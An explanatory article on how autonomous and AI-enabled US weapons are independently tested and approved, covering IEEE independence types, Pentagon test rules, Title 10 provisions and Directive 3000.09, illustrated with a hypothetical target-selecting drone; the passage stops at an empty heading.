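# Independent testing of autonomous and AI-enabled defence systems

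## What is tested, and what makes a tester independent

Independent testing of autonomous and AI-enabled defence systems is testing by people who neither built the systems nor are responsible for delivering them. The systems range from software that identifies vehicles in aerial video to weapons that can find and attack a target without further orders. Manufacturers test their own systems, and the military offices that buy them test them again. For the riskier systems, armed forces add testers from outside both groups. Most of the public record on this testing, and most of its vocabulary, comes from the United States.

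According to *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, these systems are harder to test than earlier weapons because their choices are hard to explain and their behaviour is sensitive to their training data.

### The basic terms

Verification means checking a system against its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it, or, in the wording of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), "in the most realistic environment achievable". The distinction matters because a system can pass one and fail the other. Practitioners often run the two together as "V&V", as the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of an expert committee's review of Space Shuttle software, already noted. Machine-learning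 engineers also use the term "validation data" for examples that they use to tune a model during training, which is unrelated to checking whether a system meets its users' needs.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. The programme office (the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost and schedule) runs or commissions it to find faults and check specifications. For the US Air Force, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as covering components, how hardware and software fit together, and compliance with the contract. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions, and an organisation separate from the developer runs the test. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the main US directive on autonomous weapons, requires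 both, along with verification and validation.

The manufacturer's own tests come before either. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis, Freeman and colleagues (2024) point out that the three stages differ in their aims, in who is in charge and in how realistic they are. Results from one stage are therefore hard to combine with results from the next.

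### An invented drone

Suppose an army buys a loitering attack drone, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. It has a conventional autopilot and a recogniser that labels vehicles in the camera picture. The drone selects the target, and an operator on the ground can only abort the attack. US policy would therefore class it as an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The drone and all figures about it are hypothetical.

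The specification might require a drone's recogniser to find nine in ten armoured vehicles at two kilometres in daylight. A drone that does so passes verification, but it may well fail validation if the army mostly fights at dusk.

The autopilot is ordinary software. Programmers wrote its rules line by line: hold this height, fly to that point, turn back at the boundary. It can fail through a coding error, a bad map or a jammed satellite signal, and such failures can kill. But testers know how to look for them, and can usually reproduce a failure by feeding in the same inputs, then trace it to a line of code or a sensor.

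The recogniser is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contrasts learned models with hand-coded logic and warns that the models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Some systems also keep changing after delivery. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "learning" AI and calls systems that stay fixed "learned" AI, as Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports. The drone's recogniser is fixed, so the army can at least test the version it will fly.

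A recogniser can miss a target or label something else as a target. Say the camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 120 are enemy armour. The recogniser flags 100 vehicles as enemy armour, and 90 of those flags are right.

- Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/100, or 90 per cent.
- Recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 90/120, or 75 per cent.
- Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it labels correctly, is 960/1,000, or 96 per cent.

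All three describe the same performance. A sales brochure could print the 96 and leave out the ten civilian lorries.

Averages also hide patterns in a system's errors. In a worked example of target detection in drone video, Seif and colleagues found that most wrong or missing detections were near the edges of the picture. A tester who knows this can check whether the drone ever has to commit to a target that has only just come into view.

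The maker's claims are meant to apply within an operating envelope, the stated conditions of terrain, weather, targets and enemy action in which the system is supposed to work. If the autopilot works in winds of 10 and 20 knots, testers can be fairly confident that it will work at 15. They can be much less confident about the recogniser. Success in bright sun and in deep snow does not establish that it will work in patchy snow, because nobody can say with confidence which features of the picture the network relies on. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the unknown performance that black-box components cause in untested scenarios as one of the field's main problems.

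The operator may look away, trust a wrong label or press the abort button a second late. Even a good operator can fail if the radio link drops or the video is delayed by three seconds.

Problems can also arise when the parts are combined. Engineers may have to compress the recogniser's network to fit the drone's small processor, and the compressed version may make mistakes that the laboratory version did not. A high score for the recogniser on a desktop computer is useful evidence, but it does not show how well the recogniser will perform on the drone. The Department of Defense manual directs operational testers to consider the effects of compression where it applies, and to concentrate on models as integrated with the rest of the system.

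### Three kinds of independence

The most useful account of tester independence comes from software engineering and predates today's learned components. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set it out in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, on software verification and validation, which divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has revised the standard several times since and issued the current edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

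Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If a tool, such as a large simulator, would cost too much to duplicate, they may share the developer's. They then have to test that tool, because a fault in it can hide a fault in the software.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from both the developer and the programme's management, and that they choose which parts to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. They report their findings to the developer and the programme at the same time, without needing anyone's approval.

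Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testers' budget, and so cannot spend it on a late product. IEEE's definition requires only that the money be controlled from outside the development organisation, while the National Academies committee on the Shuttle wanted it controlled from outside the programme team as well. A laboratory funded by the programme office could therefore meet IEEE's definition but not the committee's.

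IEEE treats independence as a matter of degree and describes five common arrangements. The strictest, called classical, gives a separate organisation all three kinds of independence in full. Regulations and standards generally require this arrangement where a software error could cause deaths. In the loosest, called embedded, the checkers work beside the developers, attend the same reviews and have minimal independence of any kind.

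Placing the drone's possible testers on the IEEE scheme takes some judgement, because IEEE did not write it for military use. One possible tester is the operational test agency, a body within a US armed service that runs operational tests and does not answer to the programme office.

| Tester | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own test team | Partial, if its members did not write the software | Weak: same company, same deadlines | Weak: the manufacturer controls the budget |
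| Programme office | Partial: separate staff, but often the manufacturer's data and tools | Independent of the manufacturer, not of the programme | Independent of the manufacturer, not of the programme |
| Service test agency | Strong, if it can get the data | Strong towards manufacturer and programme | Depends on whether the programme pays for the test |
| Outside laboratory | Strong, if it has the expertise | Depends on who picks the tests and who controls the report | Depends on who pays |

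An outside laboratory is less independent than a colonel in the test agency if the manufacturer hires it, chooses the test conditions and can suppress the report.

The colonel's freedom is also limited, because the agency belongs to the ministry that wants the drone. The Shuttle committee described how one naval laboratory wrote the software for the US Navy's Trident submarines and a separate naval laboratory checked it. By its own definitions, the committee was right to count this as classical independence, the strictest form, but both laboratories were still part of the Navy.

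The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme partly funded the office's software checks, so the committee concluded that the office was not financially independent.

Calling a tester "independent" therefore means little without saying of whom. A ministry typically appoints the head of its test agency, sets the staffing and decides how much of a report the public may read. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approved the 2024 manual, can also approve exceptions to it for the systems that office oversees. US law has the director report to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, which makes the director less dependent on the Pentagon but not fully independent of it. Sharing an employer with the developer probably matters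 little when the tester is looking for faults in a recogniser, since one naval laboratory has no great stake in another's code. It matters more when the test result bears on whether the service should have the weapon at all.

### Why buyers want a separate tester

The most obvious reason for a tester to be independent is incentives. IEEE warns that when a company checks its own product, colleagues may press the checkers to be lenient, and managers may divert the test budget to solving development problems. A programme office faces similar but milder pressures, because its staff are responsible for delivering on time and a bad result means delay.

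US Air Force representatives told the Shuttle committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. They also believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team made developers more careful. These claims are plausible, but the Air Force was describing its own practice, and its testimony included no error counts or comparison with projects that had no independent checkers.

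Even honest developers miss errors because of their assumptions, and a checker who shares those assumptions will tend to miss the same errors. With a learned component, the shared assumption is often in the data. Suppose the drone's maker filmed all its vehicles at one desert range in summer, then set aside a tenth of the film for testing. The recogniser could score very well on that tenth without ever having been trained or tested on footage with mud in it.

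The Department of Defense deals with this by dividing the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. Developers and testers share a third set for testing, so that both measure the same thing. The testers keep a fourth set that the developers never receive. It has no examples in common with the others, and it includes conditions unlike those in training. This set must stay secret because a developer who can see the test data will end up adjusting the model to it, perhaps without meaning to.

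A developer who sets the test conditions can also make the product look better without any dishonesty, because the amount of civilian traffic in the trial largely determines the headline precision figure. The drone's precision was 90 per cent when 12 in every 100 vehicles were targets. On a busy civilian road where only 10 in every 1,000 are targets, the same software with the same error rates would find seven or eight of the ten targets and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 990 vehicles. Its precision would fall to about 40 per cent, meaning most of its flags would be wrong.

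### What the separate tester lacks

The first drawback of a tester's distance from the developer is usually poorer access to information. Developers of learned components generate large amounts of evidence, but Seif and colleagues observe that it is typically proprietary and so unavailable to the Pentagon as the buyer. The military may also hold sensitive data that would improve the model but that it cannot give to the company. In the worst case, testers do not know that a system contains learned components. CNAS warns of this "hidden AI", which users may also be unaware of, and recommends contracts that require developers to disclose their design techniques.

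Testers' access to information about a system depends a good deal on the contract. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers are to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them the developer's training data, models and training methods. The programme manager has to make sure the material reaches the test team. An agency that is formally independent of the programme therefore relies on the programme to negotiate its access. If the drone's contract leaves out the training data, the agency can still fly the drone and count its errors, but it will struggle to work out why the drone mistakes a lorry for a tank or where it will do so next.

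Design knowledge is harder to write into a contract. IEEE acknowledges that in-house checkers have the advantage of knowing the system and its software. Outsiders often have little time, and they must spend the first part of it learning what the developer's staff already know. On the Shuttle, the outside contractor Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and examined other parts only after the programme had identified them as pressing. Those limits presumably made sense given the resources, but they let the programme choose part of what Intermetrics checked.

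Delay may be the most serious problem for learned components. If the drone's maker retrains the recogniser every month and the test agency takes three months to report, the report will cover a model that has already been replaced. The Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the farther the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to get back. Under a compromise that IEEE calls integrated, the checkers keep their own managers and budget but work alongside the developers, giving up some technical independence for speed. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense now requires operational testing to keep pace with model development and to continue once the system is in service.

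## From the developer's own tests to independent operational testing

In the United States, a new weapon normally passes through four stages of evaluation before mass production. The table shows these stages for the invented drone. It assumes that the army buys the drone as a major programme, the category for the most expensive purchases, and that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (its test director) oversees the operational tests. The "acquisition authority" in the last column is the senior official who decides whether a programme may enter its next phase.

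| Stage | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out | Who can halt the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's tests | The manufacturer | Training data, simulations, prototypes | Scores for the recogniser, test records, design documents | The manufacturer, or the programme office as its customer |
| Programme-office verification and validation, and developmental testing | The programme office | The specification, the manufacturer's results, early drones | Faults to fix, and evidence on whether the drone meets its specification | The acquisition authority |
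| Initial operational test | The army's operational test agency | An approved plan, drones that match the production model, ordinary soldiers, data that the developers have never seen | The agency's report | The test director, by refusing to approve the plan |
| Report and production decision | The test director's office | All the test data so far | A report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress | The acquisition authority |

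The stages overlap, because the operational testers start work long before their own test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational tests of Pentagon systems in general, requires a programme's manager to set up a joint test team when the programme begins. The team includes the operational test agency, future users, intelligence staff, safety officers and, where the system calls for them, AI specialists. It draws up a master plan that sets out the aim, method, cost and limitations of the testing and who is responsible for it. A companion chart lists the evidence needed for each coming decision. If the army has to decide whether to order the first 50 drones, for instance, the chart might call for recogniser results at dusk from at least two sites.

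The agency may use data from the manufacturer and the programme office to support its own findings. It must decide beforehand how it will judge whether the data are good enough. It must also re-examine data it has already accepted after any hardware or software change that may have affected them, which includes every retraining of the drone's recogniser.

Central supervision of developmental testing is lighter. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy only for the top category of programmes that the office oversees. For the others, the office analyses the data and advises the acquisition authority.

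Before the operational test, a readiness review covers the earlier results, unresolved technical risks, safety certificates and the entry conditions in the master plan. Soldiers then fly the drone. The agency, which reports to the head of the service, must use trained operators and realistic combat conditions, including jamming and cyberattack where the drone would face them. It must also test the whole chain of connected systems, which for the drone means the aircraft, the radio link and the control station. If the team loses or fails to collect required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

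Afterwards the agency and the director's staff analyse the same data separately. The agency reports to the service chief, the programme manager and the director.

### What the law requires

Congress created the director's post in 1983, and section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code now sets out the director's powers. The President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any dismissal, according to the April 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance, see any department records the work requires, and send observers to any operational test. Section 139 also limits the director to an advisory role in developmental testing, presumably so that the office never has to judge a drone it helped to develop.

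Congress amended section 139 in December 2025. One addition requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's office to do its job, but another requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A programme office in a hurry could cite the second requirement to argue against a long test.

The director must also report to Congress every January and, if the main report is classified or has handling restrictions, provide a version without them. This duty does not extend to the public. The Pentagon had ended public access to the director's reports by the end of August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

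The main barrier is in section 4171, which bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches from the factory, until it has completed initial operational testing. Congress last changed the section's wording in 2021, and the official text in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* matches the September 2026 copy in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. Testing cannot begin until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The Pentagon cannot decide on full production until the director has reported whether the test was adequate and whether the drone is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary may attach comments to that report but must send it to Congress unchanged.

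These safeguards are limited because section 4171 only requires the programme to complete the test, whatever the result. If the director reports that the recogniser fails at dusk, the acquisition authority can still order full production, although Congress will have the report. The section also restricts only production, so the Pentagon may send early drones into combat before it decides on full production. If it does, the director has to report as soon as practicable.

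Under Section 4171, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the initial operational test. Simulated flights alone, however many, would therefore not clear the drone for full production.

The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the drone in combat. Section 4171 applies this limit to major weapon programmes, and Instruction 5000.98 extends it to operational testing generally. The exception could be awkward for learned components, because if the army plans for the manufacturer's engineers to retrain the recogniser at a forward base, they would presumably be allowed to retrain it during the test.

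Companies that helped develop or build the drone also cannot set the criteria for collecting data or assessing performance. The director cannot hire them as advisers on the test without a written waiver, which the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews.

Of IEEE's three kinds of independence, financial independence is the weakest in this arrangement, because the law requires the programme to pay for the initial operational test from its own funds. The director's power over the plan helps, since a programme that offers too little money cannot start the test. But the test still competes with everything else in the programme's budget.

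### Extra rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems

The Department of Defense manual for these systems, number 5000.101, supplements the instruction and took effect on the same day, 9 December 2024. (The instruction incorrectly gives the manual's number as 5000.97.) The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's recogniser does. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If the maker replaced the drone's conventional autopilot with one trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, the instruction's general rules would still apply to the autopilot, but the manual's procedures would not.

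The drone's master plan must include a data card and a model card, short documents on where the data came from, how the model performs and what its limitations are. It must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The manual sets no pass marks for these measures, so the programme has to set its own in its requirements.

The plan must also describe how the testers will build and maintain the secret test set. The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent", who works with the test agency to choose and guard the data. This is practical because the programme office holds or can obtain much of the material. It also means the programme chooses one of the people who guard the test data.

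Under the manual, an evaluation "may include" testing the recogniser by itself, but it "must include" testing it inside the drone and with its operator. A test agency short of time could therefore skip the laboratory work and go straight to the range. It would still learn how often the drone errs, but it would know less about why.

The agency has to test how well soldiers can predict and interpret the drone's behaviour, including when it leaves its operating envelope. It also has to check whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether their instructions are good enough. A drone with excellent recall could do badly in these tests if operators cannot tell that it is about to dive on the wrong vehicle.

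Live-fire testing is a separate set of tests of whether a system survives attack and destroys its targets, and it also covers hostile interference with the model. For learned components, these tests must include techniques such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data the model learns from, and evasion, which presents inputs that deceive it. An enemy could use evasion by painting a pattern on a tank so that the recogniser labels it a bus.

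The programme manager and the testers must define in advance what will trigger a new evaluation after delivery, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. The test plans must state when and how often the developer trains the model, whether any training happens during the test, and what checks follow. Once the system is in service, testers must support monitoring for drift (a growing mismatch between the model's training data and the data it now receives) and ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

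The manual does not require a full operational test after every update. A plan to retest after any retraining could satisfy it, and so could a plan to retest every two years. Under the two-year plan, soldiers could receive the drone's monthly updates for up to two years without a new operational test.

### Binding rules and guidebooks

The instruction and the manual bind the Pentagon's own organisations and apply to the manufacturer through its contract. The same is true of Directive 3000.09, the main directive on autonomous weapons. The test plan must meet that directive's requirements where they apply.

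The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for developmental testing in 2025, one in February on AI-enabled systems and one in September on autonomous systems. Both are advisory, so a programme office has to follow a passage only if its contract or master plan makes that passage a requirement.

The guidebooks cover overlapping but different subjects. Software that draws boxes around vehicles for a human analyst is AI-enabled but not autonomous, and a patrol boat that follows hand-written rules may be autonomous with no learned component. The invented drone is both AI-enabled and autonomous, so its programme office could use the February guidebook for the recogniser and the September one for what the drone does with the recogniser's labels.

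### Which systems the director oversees

This section has so far described major programmes under central oversight, but many purchases are neither major nor centrally overseen. The director keeps a list of overseen programmes, which under the Department of Defense instruction includes all those that meet the legal definition of a major programme. The director can add others that may reach the cost threshold, attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical wartime capability or a militarily significant change to an existing system.

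None of these criteria mentions AI or autonomy. A cheap drone that picks its own targets could stay off the list while an expensive transport aircraft with no learned components goes on it. The director could still add the drone if they judged it a critical capability.

Section 139 allows the director to designate a smaller programme as a major one for testing purposes, and the rules on plan approval and the report to Congress then apply to it. Without the designation, the army's agency plans the drone's test itself and decides how many drones it needs. The army still has to send the director the results, but the director does not approve the plan.

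The amount of testing is supposed to depend on risk, whether or not a system is on the list. The test team estimates how much independent testing each decision requires, given the evidence already available, and assesses which threats could disable the functions the mission depends on. For the drone, a sensible estimate would probably assign more flights to testing whether it can tell lorries from tanks than to checking that the autopilot holds its height.

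### Faster routes

The formal requirements also depend on how the Pentagon buys a system. The Pentagon uses the urgent route for needs it can meet in under two years. On this route, the test strategy covers what officials must know before production and deployment, and includes an assessment afterwards. A unit at the front could receive the drone after it has been tested in daylight but before it has been tested at dusk.

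The middle-tier route, for rapid prototyping and fielding, allows the department to deliver a capability within two to five years. Congress wrote the route into Title 10 in the defence act for 2025. According to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*, Congress also let programmes keep developing a system after fielding it without starting a new programme.

Middle-tier programmes hold an "operational demonstration" instead of an initial operational test. If the drone is to go straight into service, the agency must plan the demonstration as it would an initial operational test. If the drone will move to another acquisition route first, a preliminary evaluation is enough. For programmes on the oversight list, the director must approve the test strategy by the end of the planning phase. A congressional audit found that the list held only 15 of roughly 110 active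 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, after deep staff cuts in the director's office (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

Follow-on operational tests normally check later modifications to a system, but they generally do not apply to urgent or middle-tier programmes. For a drone bought by either route, whether it was retested after a software update would therefore depend heavily on the triggers that its own programme office had helped to write.

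On the software route, a programme must deliver a first usable version within a year of committing money, then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Operational testers work inside the development process, "as resources allow", and watch the automated tests to establish whether they can trust the results. The agency chooses between a lighter assessment and an initial operational test for a release based on how much the mission depends on it. For programmes on the list, the director must approve the choice.

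Congress went further in December 2025. Section 218 of that year's defence act, which PolicyRisk prints beneath section 4171, orders the Secretary to set up an alternative test pathway. Programmes on it need neither a master plan nor an initial operational test. Instead, the service runs developmental and operational testing under a single strategy and collects raw data throughout, including the manufacturer's. The government owns the data, and the director has unrestricted access to them. The director evaluates whether the programme is learning quickly enough and heading towards an effective weapon, but may not demand a particular test or require approval before testing starts.

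There is a reasonable case for this with a recogniser that the maker retrains every month, because a single test before full production is weak evidence of how the twelfth version will perform. But it also means losing a guaranteed event at which ordinary soldiers fly the drone in realistic conditions under a plan that an outsider has approved. Section 218 calls for "early and continuous operational feedback" but sets no minimum, and it requires a process for independently validating the manufacturer's data only "if needed".

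It is unclear how many systems will take this path. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes it as available, though not guaranteed, to certain software programmes and fast-moving capabilities. That fits programmes the Secretary designates, but the act's definition also includes any acquisition programme "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025, with no mention of designation. On a broad reading, this could include many new drones. Section 218 also leaves unclear whether Congress must still receive the director's report before full production if there has been no initial operational test. It gave the Secretary until mid-June 2026 to issue guidance, and until December 2028 to report to Congress on whether the pathway has sped up delivery and improved the systems.

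## Approval rules for autonomous weapons and the requirement of human judgement

Directive 3000.09 applies whichever route the army uses to buy its drone. The Department of Defense first issued this policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and replaced it with the current version on 25 January 2023. The directive adds to the ordinary test rules and requires a senior review for some weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the department puts it into service.

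### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still find and identify possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon onto the target. An autonomous weapon, such as the invented drone, selects its own targets. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

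Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends a good deal on what counts as a specific target group. If an operator picks out a particular column of tanks on the screen, a drone that then attacks any tank in that column is still semi-autonomous, because the column is such a group. Ordering the drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside a map square does not count as selecting a group, because the definition excludes general classes and types of target.

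A weapon's classification can also depend on how its crew uses it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that its seeker will detect only the selected targets. The same missile would not qualify if the crew fired it blindly into an area full of other vehicles.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to staff officers at a headquarters probably falls under the last exclusion, even if the officers accept nearly everything it proposes.

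### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Commanders and operators of either kind of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's glossary does not define this phrase, though it defines "failure" and "operating state".

The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, so the requirement of human judgement is not a ban on them. It also does not require a person to approve every engagement, since a weapon that needed such approval would not be autonomous by the directive's definition. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly US defence act, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the requirement to mean that humans must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings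 and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

A commander might judge that only enemy armour is moving through a valley, launch the drone for half an hour and let it choose among the vehicles there. The directive leaves reviewers to decide whether that is an appropriate level of judgement. They could reasonably decide that it is if the valley is empty desert and the intelligence is fresh, but they should probably insist that an operator check each target if refugees use the road through the valley.

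Pentagon statements sometimes describe more human control than Directive 3000.09 requires. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it. The same report covers the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, which says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

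Some of the directive's other design requirements are more definite. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. Its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the weapon's, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check on a range whether the drone leaves its valley or keeps searching for targets after half an hour, but they need experiments with people to find out whether an operator could stop a wrong attack in time.

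The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

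### Testing duties

The directive's testing section covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the Pentagon's test director oversees the programme. Each system must undergo hardware and software verification and validation, as well as realistic developmental and operational testing against opponents who adapt. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, such as two nearby drones repeatedly steering each other off their targets.

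Tests of AI-enabled weapons must confirm that the military can quickly reprogram the algorithms using new data. If soldiers discover that the recogniser mistakes a certain kind of bus for a tank, they should not have to wait a year for a correction. But a quick correction can introduce new errors, so it also needs testing.

After the initial operational test, the service must test further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive bases part of this duty on the system's "operating states", which for the drone might be travelling, searching, attacking and aborting. If an update adds a state, the test director can order tests of how the drone behaves in it. If an update changes how the drone can move between states, the director can order a new operational test of the whole system.

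This scheme suits the autopilot better than the recogniser. Retraining the recogniser can change which vehicles the drone attacks without adding a state or a new way of moving between states. The general duty to test changes still covers retraining, but the specific triggers for larger tests may not.

It is also unclear how these duties fit with the alternative test pathway that Congress created in December 2025. The directive still calls for realistic operational testing on that pathway. But it relies on the test director to order tests after later changes, and the director cannot demand a particular test under the pathway.

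### The senior review

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, are two of the three approvers at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, takes account of risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also check that there is an adequate test plan and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For a smaller programme, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so the drone may exist only as drawings and early prototypes at that point.

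By the second review, the service must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls, its training and its doctrine allow appropriate human judgement. Testing must have assessed how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that the service can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The service also needs a way of monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.

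The directive sets no pass mark for this evidence. The test director is not one of the approvers, and an unfavourable report from the director does not automatically block approval.

"Fielding" means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The army could therefore fly the drone in a large exercise without the second approval, but it would need that approval before sending the same prototype to a war zone.

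An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". Because the services submit weapons for review, the army would be the first to decide whether the approval still covers the twelfth monthly version of the recogniser.

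### Exemptions, and the drone in two versions

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing duties:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only materiel;
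- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

The maker could offer the drone in two versions. In one, the recogniser draws boxes around vehicles and the operator clicks on the one to attack. In the other, the drone selects the target and the operator can only abort. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review, and a weapon is exempt if the answer to any of the questions is "yes".

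| Question | Operator picks each target | Drone picks its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, semi-autonomous use only | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised defence of staffed bases or crewed platforms against materiel? | No | No, it hunts tanks |
| Is it an operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel? | No | No |
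| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | No | No, it carries explosives |
| Result | No senior review | Senior review before formal development and again before fielding |

The exempt version still needs a legal review, and the programme is supposed to record why the exemption applies, both before formal development and before fielding.

The two versions may differ only in their software, so the directive requires the review for any weapon that has both modes, and for an existing weapon that a modification makes autonomous, unless another exemption applies. Commanders in the field also need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. These rules do not address an operator who clicks on every box within a second of its appearing. The drone stays exempt because a person formally selects each target, even though the recogniser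 is in effect choosing.

### Waivers and the working group

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing duties. Under the December 2025 defence act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must identify the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues recommend amending the law to require an update when a waiver runs past its expected end. An earlier act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.

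A working group supports the approvers. Its members come from the three under secretaries' offices, the General Counsel, the Pentagon's chief AI office, the test director's office and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. The group also advises on whether a weapon needs the review if a service asks, but the directive does not require it to look for weapons that a service has failed to submit.

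### The dispute over the standard

The most common complaint about the directive concerns its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes has lacked a clear definition. Testers cannot fail a drone for allowing too little judgement unless someone has decided how much is enough. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the definitions also need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

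Critics also object that the review is internal. The approvers are independent of the manufacturer and the programme office, but they work for the department that wants the weapon. One of the three who approve fielding also oversees weapons buying. The directive does not require them to publish their decisions or reasons. The reports to Congress provide some outside check on the process but do not give Congress a vote on a particular weapon.

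The case for a flexible standard is that weapons differ too much for a single rule. A gun defending a ship against a salvo of missiles must fire within seconds, so requiring an operator to approve each shot would make it useless. The operator of a drone that circles for half an hour usually has time to look at the target. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of the directive into law, but they also worry that fixed rules could be too rigid or soon go out of date. They suggest that Congress could make any detailed rules expire after a year or two.

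No single level of human involvement suits every weapon, as the defenders argue, but officials can still set a precise standard for each weapon under a flexible general one. For the drone, they could require that it wait at least ten seconds between selecting a target and diving, and that operators in trials stop nine in ten attacks on the wrong vehicle. Testers could then measure whether the drone met the standard. The directive allows reviewers to set such conditions but does not require them to.

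### Memorandum 11

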